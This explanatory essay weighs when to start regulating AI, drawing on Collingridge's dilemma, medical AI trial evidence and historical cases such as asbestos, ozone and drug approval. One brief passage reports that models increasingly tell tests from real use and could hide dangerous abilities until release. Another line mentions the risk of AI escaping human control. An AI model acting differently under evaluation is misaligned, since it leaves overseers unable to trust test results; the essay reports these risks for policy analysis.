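# Deciding When to Start Limiting AI, and Why It Is Hard

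## What makes the starting point the hard part?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry, summarise research and operate a computer. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than a hundred independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The abilities that make these models useful also make them risky. A model that writes working code can help write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might help somebody plan an attack.

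Governments and the companies that build AI may decide to limit it. A limit is any binding restriction on building, testing, releasing or using AI, and limits vary greatly in severity. Disclosure is among the mildest. It requires the developer to publish, or give a regulator, what it knows about a model's abilities and failures. A testing duty is stricter, because a bad result can delay release. Restricted access keeps a model, or some of its abilities, for approved users such as security researchers. Under licensing, nobody may train or release a model above a certain level until an authority agrees, so the developer has to make the case for going ahead. A pause temporarily stops all training or release of more capable models. Little of this was law at the start of 2026. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks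 as their models improve, but such measures remained largely voluntary, and only a few regulatory regimes had begun to make them legal duties.

Which limit to choose and when to start it depend on each other. A government can impose a disclosure duty on limited evidence because an unnecessary one does little harm, whereas a pause needs a stronger case and so tends to come later, if at all. In *When to Regulate AI* (2023), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman concluded that for emerging technologies the true question is when to regulate, not whether. The Chinese government's 2017 AI development plan forecast the country's first AI laws and regulations for 2025.

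### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard account of why the date is hard to choose comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects and be able to change it. But they seldom have the knowledge and the ability at the same time.

The information problem is that when a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows what needs changing. Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, people could easily have altered how cars were built and used, but they could not have predicted air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Chesterman recalls that a British Royal Commission studied the risks of cars in 1906 and thought the main one was the dust they threw up.

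The power problem is that by the time a technology's harms are plain, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". Technologies become entrenched as other technologies come to depend on them, so that changing one means changing many. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) points to further obstacles in his work that later writers mostly pass over. Competition between firms or countries narrows the options, since rivals try to perfect the same design and stop looking for another. Experts whose commissions depend on a technology tend to be too optimistic about it. Large scale also slows correction, and Collingridge looked for its signs (long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs, specialised infrastructure) in cases from high-rise housing to the US space shuttle. Frontier AI shows at least some of these signs. Developers have, for example,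 announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

Collingridge did not conclude that control is hopeless, but he put little faith in better forecasting, because he thought people making decisions about a young technology cannot even assign probabilities to its consequences. He favoured decisions that are corrigible, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and correct it at little expense. He therefore preferred small units over large ones, low fixed costs, several technologies in use at once, and steps small enough to reverse. AI developers already face choices of this kind. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download.

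Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much of it is worth buying. If no one in 1908 could foresee how cars would affect the air, no one could have judged how much to spend on monitoring it either. Total ignorance also gives no reason to prefer the reversible path. Collingridge's remedy therefore requires some of the foresight he said people could not have. Croy thinks people often do have some. He argues that nobody in 1990 could predict every consequence of adopting electric cars, but people could forecast the consequences far more accurately than anyone could have done for the car in 1908. Where knowledge is scarce, he recommends making sure that at least some of the options under development are reversible. This rule is weaker than Collingridge's and easier to defend, and it replaces an all-or-nothing problem with the question of how much people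 must know before a given limit is worth imposing.

### Where the dilemma gives way

Societies have sometimes controlled technologies well, which would never happen if the dilemma held strictly. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found cases of successful control both early and late in a technology's development.

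People foresaw some risks early because new technologies often do damage in familiar ways. A new industrial process still burns fuel and leaves waste, and scientists know the effects of both. As Parson puts it, innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". In the early 1970s, when biologists began to combine DNA from different organisms, some experts feared that modified organisms might spread catastrophically. Researchers observed a moratorium while they assessed the danger, then went ahead under tighter laboratory rules.

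Governments have brought other technologies under control after they were in wide use. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments made manufacturers clean them up. Chlorofluorocarbons were already used on a large scale when the chemists Mario Molina and F. S. Rowland showed in 1974 that chlorine from these compounds destroys stratospheric ozone, and governments gradually brought them under control. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the strongest case of his dilemma, but Parson counts it as a success because engineers built layers of redundant safeguards into a small number of plants with competent operators, and almost nobody opposed strict control. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, challenge the dilemma's theoretical assumptions about time, knowledge and power.

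So the dilemma describes a tendency that is stronger in some cases than in others, and it looks strong for AI. Parson finds that control is hardest when a technology offers a general capability with many possible uses, because the harm then depends on how people choose to use it, which takes time to become clear. He also lists AI among the technologies that have one name but no clear boundary. A rule that covers everything called AI can restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work that goes by another name. He counts late corrections as successes only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly while regulators catch up.

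The pressure probably also varies between AI risks. If AI helps someone make a known pathogen, only the means are new, so biologists can say a good deal about the harm in advance. There is no record of a system escaping human control, so the evidence for that risk comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

### Two ways of being wrong

Anyone who sets a starting date can err in two ways. They can restrict something that would have proved safe (a false alarm) or fail to restrict something that proves harmful (a missed warning).

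When the test scores of dangerous and harmless models overlap, reducing missed warnings (dangerous models left unrestricted) usually increases false alarms (harmless models restricted), and vice versa. As an invented example, suppose regulators test 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and the dangerous ones tend to score higher. If the regulators restrict every model that scores above 80, they might stop 5 dangerous models and 3 harmless ones. If they lower the bar to 60, they might stop 9 dangerous models and 25 harmless ones. Missed warnings would fall from 5 to 1, while false alarms would rise from 3 to 25.

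A better test, on which the groups overlap less, would reduce both errors. But developing one takes time, and regulators who wait for it leave the models unrestricted and accept a higher risk of a missed warning until the test is ready.

Either error is also hard to learn from. A missed warning tends to leave victims, but a false alarm keeps a safe product off the market, so nobody finds out that it was safe. Even a good outcome can be ambiguous. The DNA experiments went ahead without catastrophe, and Parson says one may read this as sound risk assessment or as luck.

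The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the position this leaves policymakers in the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers who act too early may end up "entrenching ineffective interventions", or even harmful ones. If they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious damage. This is close to Collingridge's argument, except that he feared people would know too little early on to justify any control, while the *Safety Report* warns that they may act anyway and that bad regulations can become entrenched just as technologies can. Where waiting is too dangerous, Parson would have governments accept broader controls than they can precisely justify, provided regulators can later loosen or tighten them.

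### Three dates

"Too early" and "too late" only make sense relative to some event, and there are three candidates. The first is when a harm becomes possible, because a model that could cause it exists and someone could use it that way. The second is when the harm becomes visible through a test, an incident or research. The third is when a rule takes effect.

Cars were polluting the air of Los Angeles before the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced the city's smog to their emissions in the 1950s, and regulation came after his discovery. The DNA researchers, by contrast, stopped work before anyone knew whether the harm they feared was possible.

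With AI, the date when a harm becomes possible can pass without anybody noticing. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and this could keep a dangerous ability hidden until after release.

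Writers on technology policy call the delay between a visible harm and a working rule the pacing problem. (The term does not refer to proposals to slow AI down.) The writer Larry Downes put it in its usual form in 2009: technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. The policy analyst Adam Thierer gives three causes in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018): innovations combine to produce more innovations, helped by steadily cheaper computing; the public adopts each new tool quickly and expects a better one; and government has become worse at adapting.

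The Collingridge dilemma differs from this problem, although Thierer regards them as the same. A parliament able to legislate overnight would still not have known in 1908 what to legislate about. Its speed would let it wait until a harm became visible and still act before the technology was entrenched. Real legislatures have little room to wait. In 2023 Chesterman described the European Union as preparing to enact the first major AI law. The European Commission's powers to enforce the act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications*, a commentary on the *Safety Report* from a British research institute.

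Some arithmetic gives a sense of the lag. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need and "complete" means succeed half the time. In November 2026 its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Suppose that rate holds and a law takes two years from first draft to taking effect. Then:

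24 months ÷ 3.6 months per doubling ≈ 6.7 doublings, and 2^6.7 ≈ 100

By the time the law arrives, models can complete tasks about a hundred times as long as when drafting began. If they could do one hour of skilled work at the start, they can do a hundred hours, or two and a half working weeks, at the end. Each further year of delay multiplies the figure by about ten. A doubling time 10% longer or shorter would change the factor of 100 to roughly 67 or 170. That is about the right margin to consider, since ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis under various assumptions in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time never moved by as much as 10%.

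By the same calculation, a legislature that wants its rule in force by the time models reach a worrying level would have to begin drafting when they are at a hundredth of that level. Its members would then be looking at systems that seem far from dangerous, and the visible evidence would favor the bill's opponents.

These figures illustrate the lag but do not measure danger. A dangerous ability might appear at the second of those 6.7 doublings, or at none of them. A task a hundred times as long is not a hundred times as hard for a model, and equal multiples of task length do not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is tenfold. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally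 have no good y*, argues more generally that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how many times better.

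## What is lost if limits come too early?

If AI is limited because of a false alarm, people lose whatever benefits the restricted technology would have brought them in the meantime. Medicine is the best place to look for evidence of that loss, because researchers can assign some patients to AI-assisted care and others to ordinary care, then compare the outcomes. Results so far range from clear gains to no detectable effect.

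### What trials in medicine have measured

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, places the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the main breast-screening trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's public programme to have their mammograms read with or without AI software. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram for risk, sent high-risk ones to two radiologists and the rest to one, and helped the radiologists spot cancers. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and their reading work fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper.

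Finding more cancers does not prove that women are better off, since some tumours would never have caused trouble. A stricter check is to count interval cancers, which are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the MASAI trial did not establish a reduction. It was designed to show only that AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse, and it did. Radiologists with AI also caught a larger share of the cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) without wrongly flagging more healthy women. The trial gives good evidence that AI-supported reading finds more cancers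 with much less work, but it has not shown that fewer women die.

The evidence on AI advice in clinics is weaker. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior doctor to consult. Its tool, AI Consult, passes their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and flags possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

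A randomised trial at the same clinics then tested whether fewer errors meant healthier patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. But the groups were unevenly spread across clinics (one had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the AI group had about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Reviewers again rated the AI group's recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as better, but because the tool corrects notes, it may have improved the records more than the care.

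A small benefit might still be worth having, because the model cost only four US cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about fifteen cents per patient. But showing a modest effect on deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients, Agweyu and colleagues report, so evidence of benefit can take as long to gather as evidence of harm.

Drugs are slower still. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find a protein involved in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease that no current therapy reverses, and to design a molecule, rentosertib, that blocks it. BiopharmaTrend's *AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor Shows Lung Function Gains in IPF* reports that in a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising but early, with only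 about 18 patients in each group.

Of the drugs credited to AI, the furthest along is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. In two large trials, of 693 and 1,108 adults, about 70% of those taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, according to ChemXplore's *Takeda's Zasocitinib*. In another trial, of 606 people, it cleared the skin completely in more than 35% of patients, over two and a half times the rate for a rival pill. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is due to decide on it in early 2027. No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that even zasocitinib's status as AI-discovered is disputed, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than others in first-stage safety trials, but Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered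 drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026) warns that the advantage may not last into later stages. Verge Genomics' candidate for the nerve disease ALS has already failed.

### Time saved and time people think they saved

Many of the benefits people claim for AI at work are time savings. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, are a useful test of these claims because hospital computers log how long doctors spend writing notes.

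*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes or to neither. One scribe cut time spent on notes by 9.5%, and the other made no significant difference. Physicians used the scribes in only about three in ten visits. A larger study without random assignment compared more than 1,800 users with 6,770 other clinicians and found that users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, the users saw half a patient more per week, and the time they worked outside office hours stayed about the same.

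Clinicians report much larger savings. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 79 clinicians at a Hawaiian medical group before and after a three-month pilot. Before the pilot, 25 said they spent eight or more hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and afterwards only 6 did. But in the logs of the heaviest users, who should have gained most, out-of-hours work fell only from 27 minutes a day to 24, which may be chance. Their total time on notes fell by 13.6 minutes a day.

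The clinicians may still have benefited. In the Los Angeles trial, even physicians whose scribe saved no significant time reported a lighter workload. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but the study had no comparison group, so the improvement is harder to attribute to the software.

Software developers have also misjudged how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, describes an early 2025 trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random half. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the trial is no guide to how much time AI saves programmers now, but it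 shows that people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds up their own work or slows it down.

The best-known figure on science is also self-reported. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Most of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google. They recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have drawn in heavy AI users, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Of the scientists who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking what the AI produced. The true saving could be large, but no logs or controlled comparison support the seven-hour figure. OpenAI's survey of scientists, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), offers even less of a measurement, reporting that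 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field.

Published papers provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to identify research that had used AI. It found that scientists who used AI gained influence, while science as a whole covered less ground. One of the researchers, James Evans, told the radio station WKMS (2026) that science was narrowing around what the tools can do. The study looked back at existing work, so it cannot prove that AI caused the narrowing. If AI did cause it, adding up the benefits to individual scientists would overstate the benefit to society.

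### When a promising tool fails in use

A limit can delay a benefit only if that benefit would otherwise have reached people, and some promised benefits never do. The standard example is a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs prompt treatment. Epic, a large American maker of hospital record software, built the model to score each patient's risk, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outsiders had adequately evaluated it.

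Wong and colleagues did so in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), using 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They first measured how often the model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, and at Michigan the model scored 0.63. At a typical alert setting it flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, yet it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. About one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis:

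(2,552 − 1,709) ÷ 6,971 = 843 ÷ 6,971 ≈ 12%

Staff who see seven needless alerts for each useful one soon learn to ignore them. Epic has since revised the tool.

Penda's managers had the same problem. Their first version of AI Consult gave advice only when clinicians asked for it, which they did in only about 60% of visits. The second ran automatically, and in testing it gave too many urgent warnings until the team made the criteria more lenient. Even so, clinicians in the randomised trial fully followed only 19.5% of the urgent warnings that experts later reviewed, though the experts rated more than nine in ten warnings safe and appropriate. Korom and colleagues argue that the main obstacle in health care is now putting models to use, rather than their quality. Before it used any language model, Penda raised adherence to treatment guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year through simple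 rule-based reminders and other improvements.

The sepsis case weakens the argument against early limits in one respect. A rule requiring an independent test before hospitals bought the model would have done patients little harm and spared staff thousands of alerts. But nobody can tell a good tool from a poor one until both have been tested, so regulators would have had to impose the same rule on the breast-screening software, where waiting does more harm.

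### Which limit delays which benefit

A limit on frontier models and a limit on medical software affect different people. The table compares five kinds of limit against three of the benefits above, assuming that each limit applies only to new products, not to those already in use.

| Limit | Breast-screening software | AI advice and note-taking in clinics | Drug design and other research |
|---|---|---|---|
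| Disclosure by frontier developers | No delay | Little or no delay | Little or no delay |
| Safety tests before a frontier model's release | No delay | Current tools stay, upgrades wait | Current tools stay, upgrades wait |
| Approved users only for advanced biology abilities | No delay | Little delay | Delay for scientists without approval |
| Licence for new medical software | New products wait | New products wait | No delay to design |
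| Pause in training stronger models | No delay | Current tools stay, upgrades stop | Discoveries that need stronger models wait |

The software in MASAI shows why the first column is mostly empty. It is a specialised image-reading program, and according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* it already has US and European approval. A limit on general-purpose models would not affect it unless lawmakers wrote the rule broadly enough to cover everything called AI.

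Suppose a country screens a million women a year for breast cancer, and a new medical licensing step delays an AI program as good as the one in the MASAI trial by two years. At MASAI's rates, radiologists would find about 2,800 fewer cancers at screening (1.4 per 1,000 women, times two million). Some of those cancers would never have done harm, and the next screening round would catch others. There would be about 420 more interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, though the trial's results are also consistent with no difference. The length of the delay depends on what proof regulators require. MASAI's researchers enrolled their first patients in 2021 and published the interval cancer results in 2026. A regulator who insisted on those results would have kept the software out for nearly five years, while one who accepted the cancer detection rate and asked for the rest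 later could have approved it much sooner.

Pausing the training of stronger models would preserve nearly all of today's measured benefits. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, which is now far from the frontier, and Penda valued fast answers over the deeper reasoning of slower models. Penda's software also accepts other models, and newer ones would probably give better advice, as Agweyu and colleagues expect. But clinicians leave so much of the existing advice unused that Penda could improve care considerably without newer models.

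The main loss from a pause would be delayed discoveries, and the length of the delay would vary by field. A mathematician can check an AI's proof against formal rules, so a year's pause could delay new theorems by about a year, but a biologist has to test a predicted protein in the laboratory. In Codreanu and colleagues' survey, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments. Where ideas are already waiting to be tested, a year without better ideas would delay treatments by less than a year, at least until the backlog runs out.

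That argument leaves out the possibility that stronger models would improve the drug candidates in the queue as well as add to them. About a third of drugs that enter phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, go on to phase 3, and 25% to 30% of those succeed there. A company that sends twelve candidates into phase 2 can therefore expect about one to get through. If a stronger model chose the twelve so well that two got through, a pause would deprive patients of a drug even though the company never ran short of candidates. Nobody has measured whether stronger general-purpose models choose better candidates. Rentosertib and zasocitinib were in trials before the current generation of models existed. Codreanu and colleagues find that scientists use general models mainly for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised ones for predictions in their own field.

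Restricting AI's biology abilities to approved users is a particularly difficult case, because the same knowledge can help make a medicine or a weapon. Large drug companies could probably get approval quickly. Small laboratories, and those in countries without an approving body, would wait longer, so the loss depends heavily on how long approval takes.

### Patients with names

Michigan Public (July 2026) reported on an infant with a heart defect. Njeri, a clinician, said she would have missed it on any other day, but AI Consult checked her work and she referred the boy to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. "That child would have just gone home," she said. Most people will remember this case rather than the randomised trial of the same tool, which found no significant effect on patients' recovery.

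The economist Thomas Schelling described this pattern in 1968. He observed that people will send money for a named child's operation, but few are moved by a report that without a sales tax, hospitals will deteriorate and slightly more patients will die. Experimental support for the idea is mixed. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that people gave about twice as much to a named child as to a cause described in statistics. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023) and found no such difference.

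Officials have other reasons to favour present patients. If a minister withdraws a working tool, the clinics that use it will complain, while the people a future model might harm can't yet be identified. Some of this preference is reasonable, because a measured benefit deserves more weight than a disputed harm of the same size. But the extra weight should depend on the quality of the evidence, and one memorable case adds very little evidence to a trial of nearly ten thousand patients.

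Opponents of early limits reply that the people harmed by a delay are just as hard to identify. Critics of slow drug approval have long made this point, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has extended it to AI by estimating how many lives would be lost to a delay. If a pause in 2027 delayed a cure for pulmonary fibrosis until 2036, a patient who died of the disease in 2035 would not know that the pause had delayed the cure, and neither would the family. On this view, a pause may protect some unknown people but harm others, and a decision-maker who counts only the possible victims of AI makes the same mistake as one who counts only its present beneficiaries.

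The reply is sound, and it also implies that the loss a limit appears to cause depends on when the limit starts. If Kenya had barred AI Consult before its launch, the boy would have gone home and nobody would have recorded a loss. If Kenya barred it now, Njeri could tell reporters exactly whom the tool had helped. The tool's medical value would be the same in both cases, but a government would find the second ban much harder to defend.

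## Have societies more often acted too late or too soon?

Nobody has a representative sample of past decisions that would settle this question. Researchers have documented many hazards that governments left alone for decades after the first warning, and far fewer restrictions that proved needless. But needless restrictions are also harder to find. Drug approval is a partial exception, because economists have found ways to measure the harm from delayed approvals.

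The best-known collection of late cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. For each of the fourteen hazards in the first volume, the contributors looked for the earliest credible warning and traced what governments did about it.

### Asbestos and the ozone layer

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were now more careful about dust. Nobody checked the man's story, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

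According to *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the first volume, strong evidence came in 1930 from two government inspectors' study of 363 asbestos workers. Of those employed for 20 years or more, 66% had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Nobody employed for less than four years had it. Britain introduced the first binding limits on dust in 1931, one year after this evidence but 33 years after the warning. The rule did little, however. It covered only parts of the manufacturing process and ignored people who worked with the finished product, such as insulation workers, whose risk was even greater. The authorities brought two prosecutions under it in 37 years.

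The cycle repeated when asbestos was linked to cancer. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. The company's directors had tried to suppress the finding. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Of 47 patients, 45 had been near asbestos, some as children playing on waste dumps. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause. Imports into what is now the European Union peaked about ten years later, and Britain and the EU adopted full bans only in 1998 and 1999. The United States banned its remaining uses in 2024, according to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.*

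One reason for the delay is that asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. Any evidence of harm therefore reflected the dust levels of decades earlier, and manufacturers could always reply, as Murray had in 1906, that conditions had since improved. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". They also describe workers who were reassured by the healthy pensioners at the factory's annual party, although they were seeing only the survivors.

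A 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that if the Dutch had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, the ban would have spared 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims and saved 41 billion of 67 billion guilders in costs. Asbestos was useful for insulating boilers and slowing fires, and in 1967 *The Lancet* called it ludicrous to outlaw a material that was "often irreplaceable". But substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s, and some American oil refineries had used mineral wool instead since the 1940s.

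The ozone layer is usually presented as the opposite case, in which governments heeded a warning. In 1974 Molina and Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, threatened the ozone layer. The US National Academy of Sciences confirmed their hypothesis two years later, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Montreal Protocol*. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) records that the agency and two others in the US banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in March 1978. The ban came four years after the warning and seven years before British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole.

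But the ban covered only one use of the chemicals. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025) shows that emissions climbed steadily until 1975 and then stayed level until 1984. People bought fewer CFC sprays, but producers made up the lost sales by promoting new uses in electronics and aerospace. Emissions then rose quickly until 1987, when the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve CFC production by 1998. By 1992 the parties had moved a complete phase-out up to 1996. So governments acted early on spray cans but late on everything else, and the ozone layer will probably not return to its pre-1980 state until sometime between 2050 and 2075.

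Industry resisted even after the treaty. OpenMind reports that in 1988 the head of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, wrote to the US Senate that the science did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. Yet DuPont had identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Pielke argues in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that the substitute made political action possible, and that political action in turn encouraged substitutes. If he is right, action on ozone depended as much on having an alternative ready as on heeding scientists.

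### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

All the cases in the agency's first volume were missed warnings. Its editors had invited industry to submit examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched for such examples themselves and collected 88 cases that someone had called needless regulation, most of them from a few books by critics of environmental and health rules.

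To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A government had to have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence", which they put at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied on reviews by international scientific bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, then on journal articles. A count of their case list gives these totals:

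| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

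The four false alarms were all American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize against a blight that came back much weaker than expected. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never arrived. From 1977 it required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats, apparently through a mechanism that does not matter in people. From the late 1960s until the early 1980s the FDA approved no new uses of radiation to kill germs in food, a practice that later reviews found safe for consumers.

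The false alarm over swine flu did the most damage. About 40 million Americans had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, which struck one in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated but fewer than one in a million of the rest. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the signs of an epidemic were clearer, but others thought distributing it would then take too long. Although the alarm proved false, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision to vaccinate was wrong given what people knew at the time.

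Four in 88 is less than 5%, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but the figure is too uncertain to support that conclusion. If all 32 unsettled cases later proved harmless, and governments had restricted every one of them, the share would be 36 in 88, or 41%. The four confirmed cases are also a poor guide to the harm limits can do. In two of them, the vaccine and the maize, the government did too much of something instead of restricting it. Saccharin stayed on sale with a label. Only the food radiation case kept people from using a useful technology.

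Their definition also makes false alarms hard to confirm, because scientists can seldom show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had put just one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" group. A restriction on a safe product could therefore remain an unsettled case indefinitely. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study labelled risks "real" where nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner accept that another team might sort the cases somewhat differently, but stand by their finding that most alleged false alarms were not false alarms.

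That narrower finding seems sound, and the choice of sample strengthens it, because more than a quarter of the critics' own favourite examples turned out to be real dangers. But the sample leaves out restrictions that nobody wrote a book about and products that companies never developed because they expected a regulator to refuse them. The late cases have a selection problem too, since the editors picked them because they were late. Some contributors had also taken part in the events. Joe Farman was one of the scientists who reported the ozone hole, and Gee had visited asbestos factories as a trade union's safety adviser. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* acknowledges that too much precaution leads to lost innovation and lost lines of research, but does not estimate how much is lost.

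### What strict drug approval costs

Medicines allow such an estimate, because companies apply to sell the same drug in several countries and regulators reach their decisions at different times.

Modern drug approval rules grew out of the thalidomide disaster. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for nausea. Around 10,000 babies were born with shortened limbs and other defects before the company withdrew it in November 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the FDA had refused to approve it since 1960, first because she found the safety data thin and then because of reports of nerve damage, though she did not yet know about the birth defects. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove a drug was effective as well as safe before selling it.

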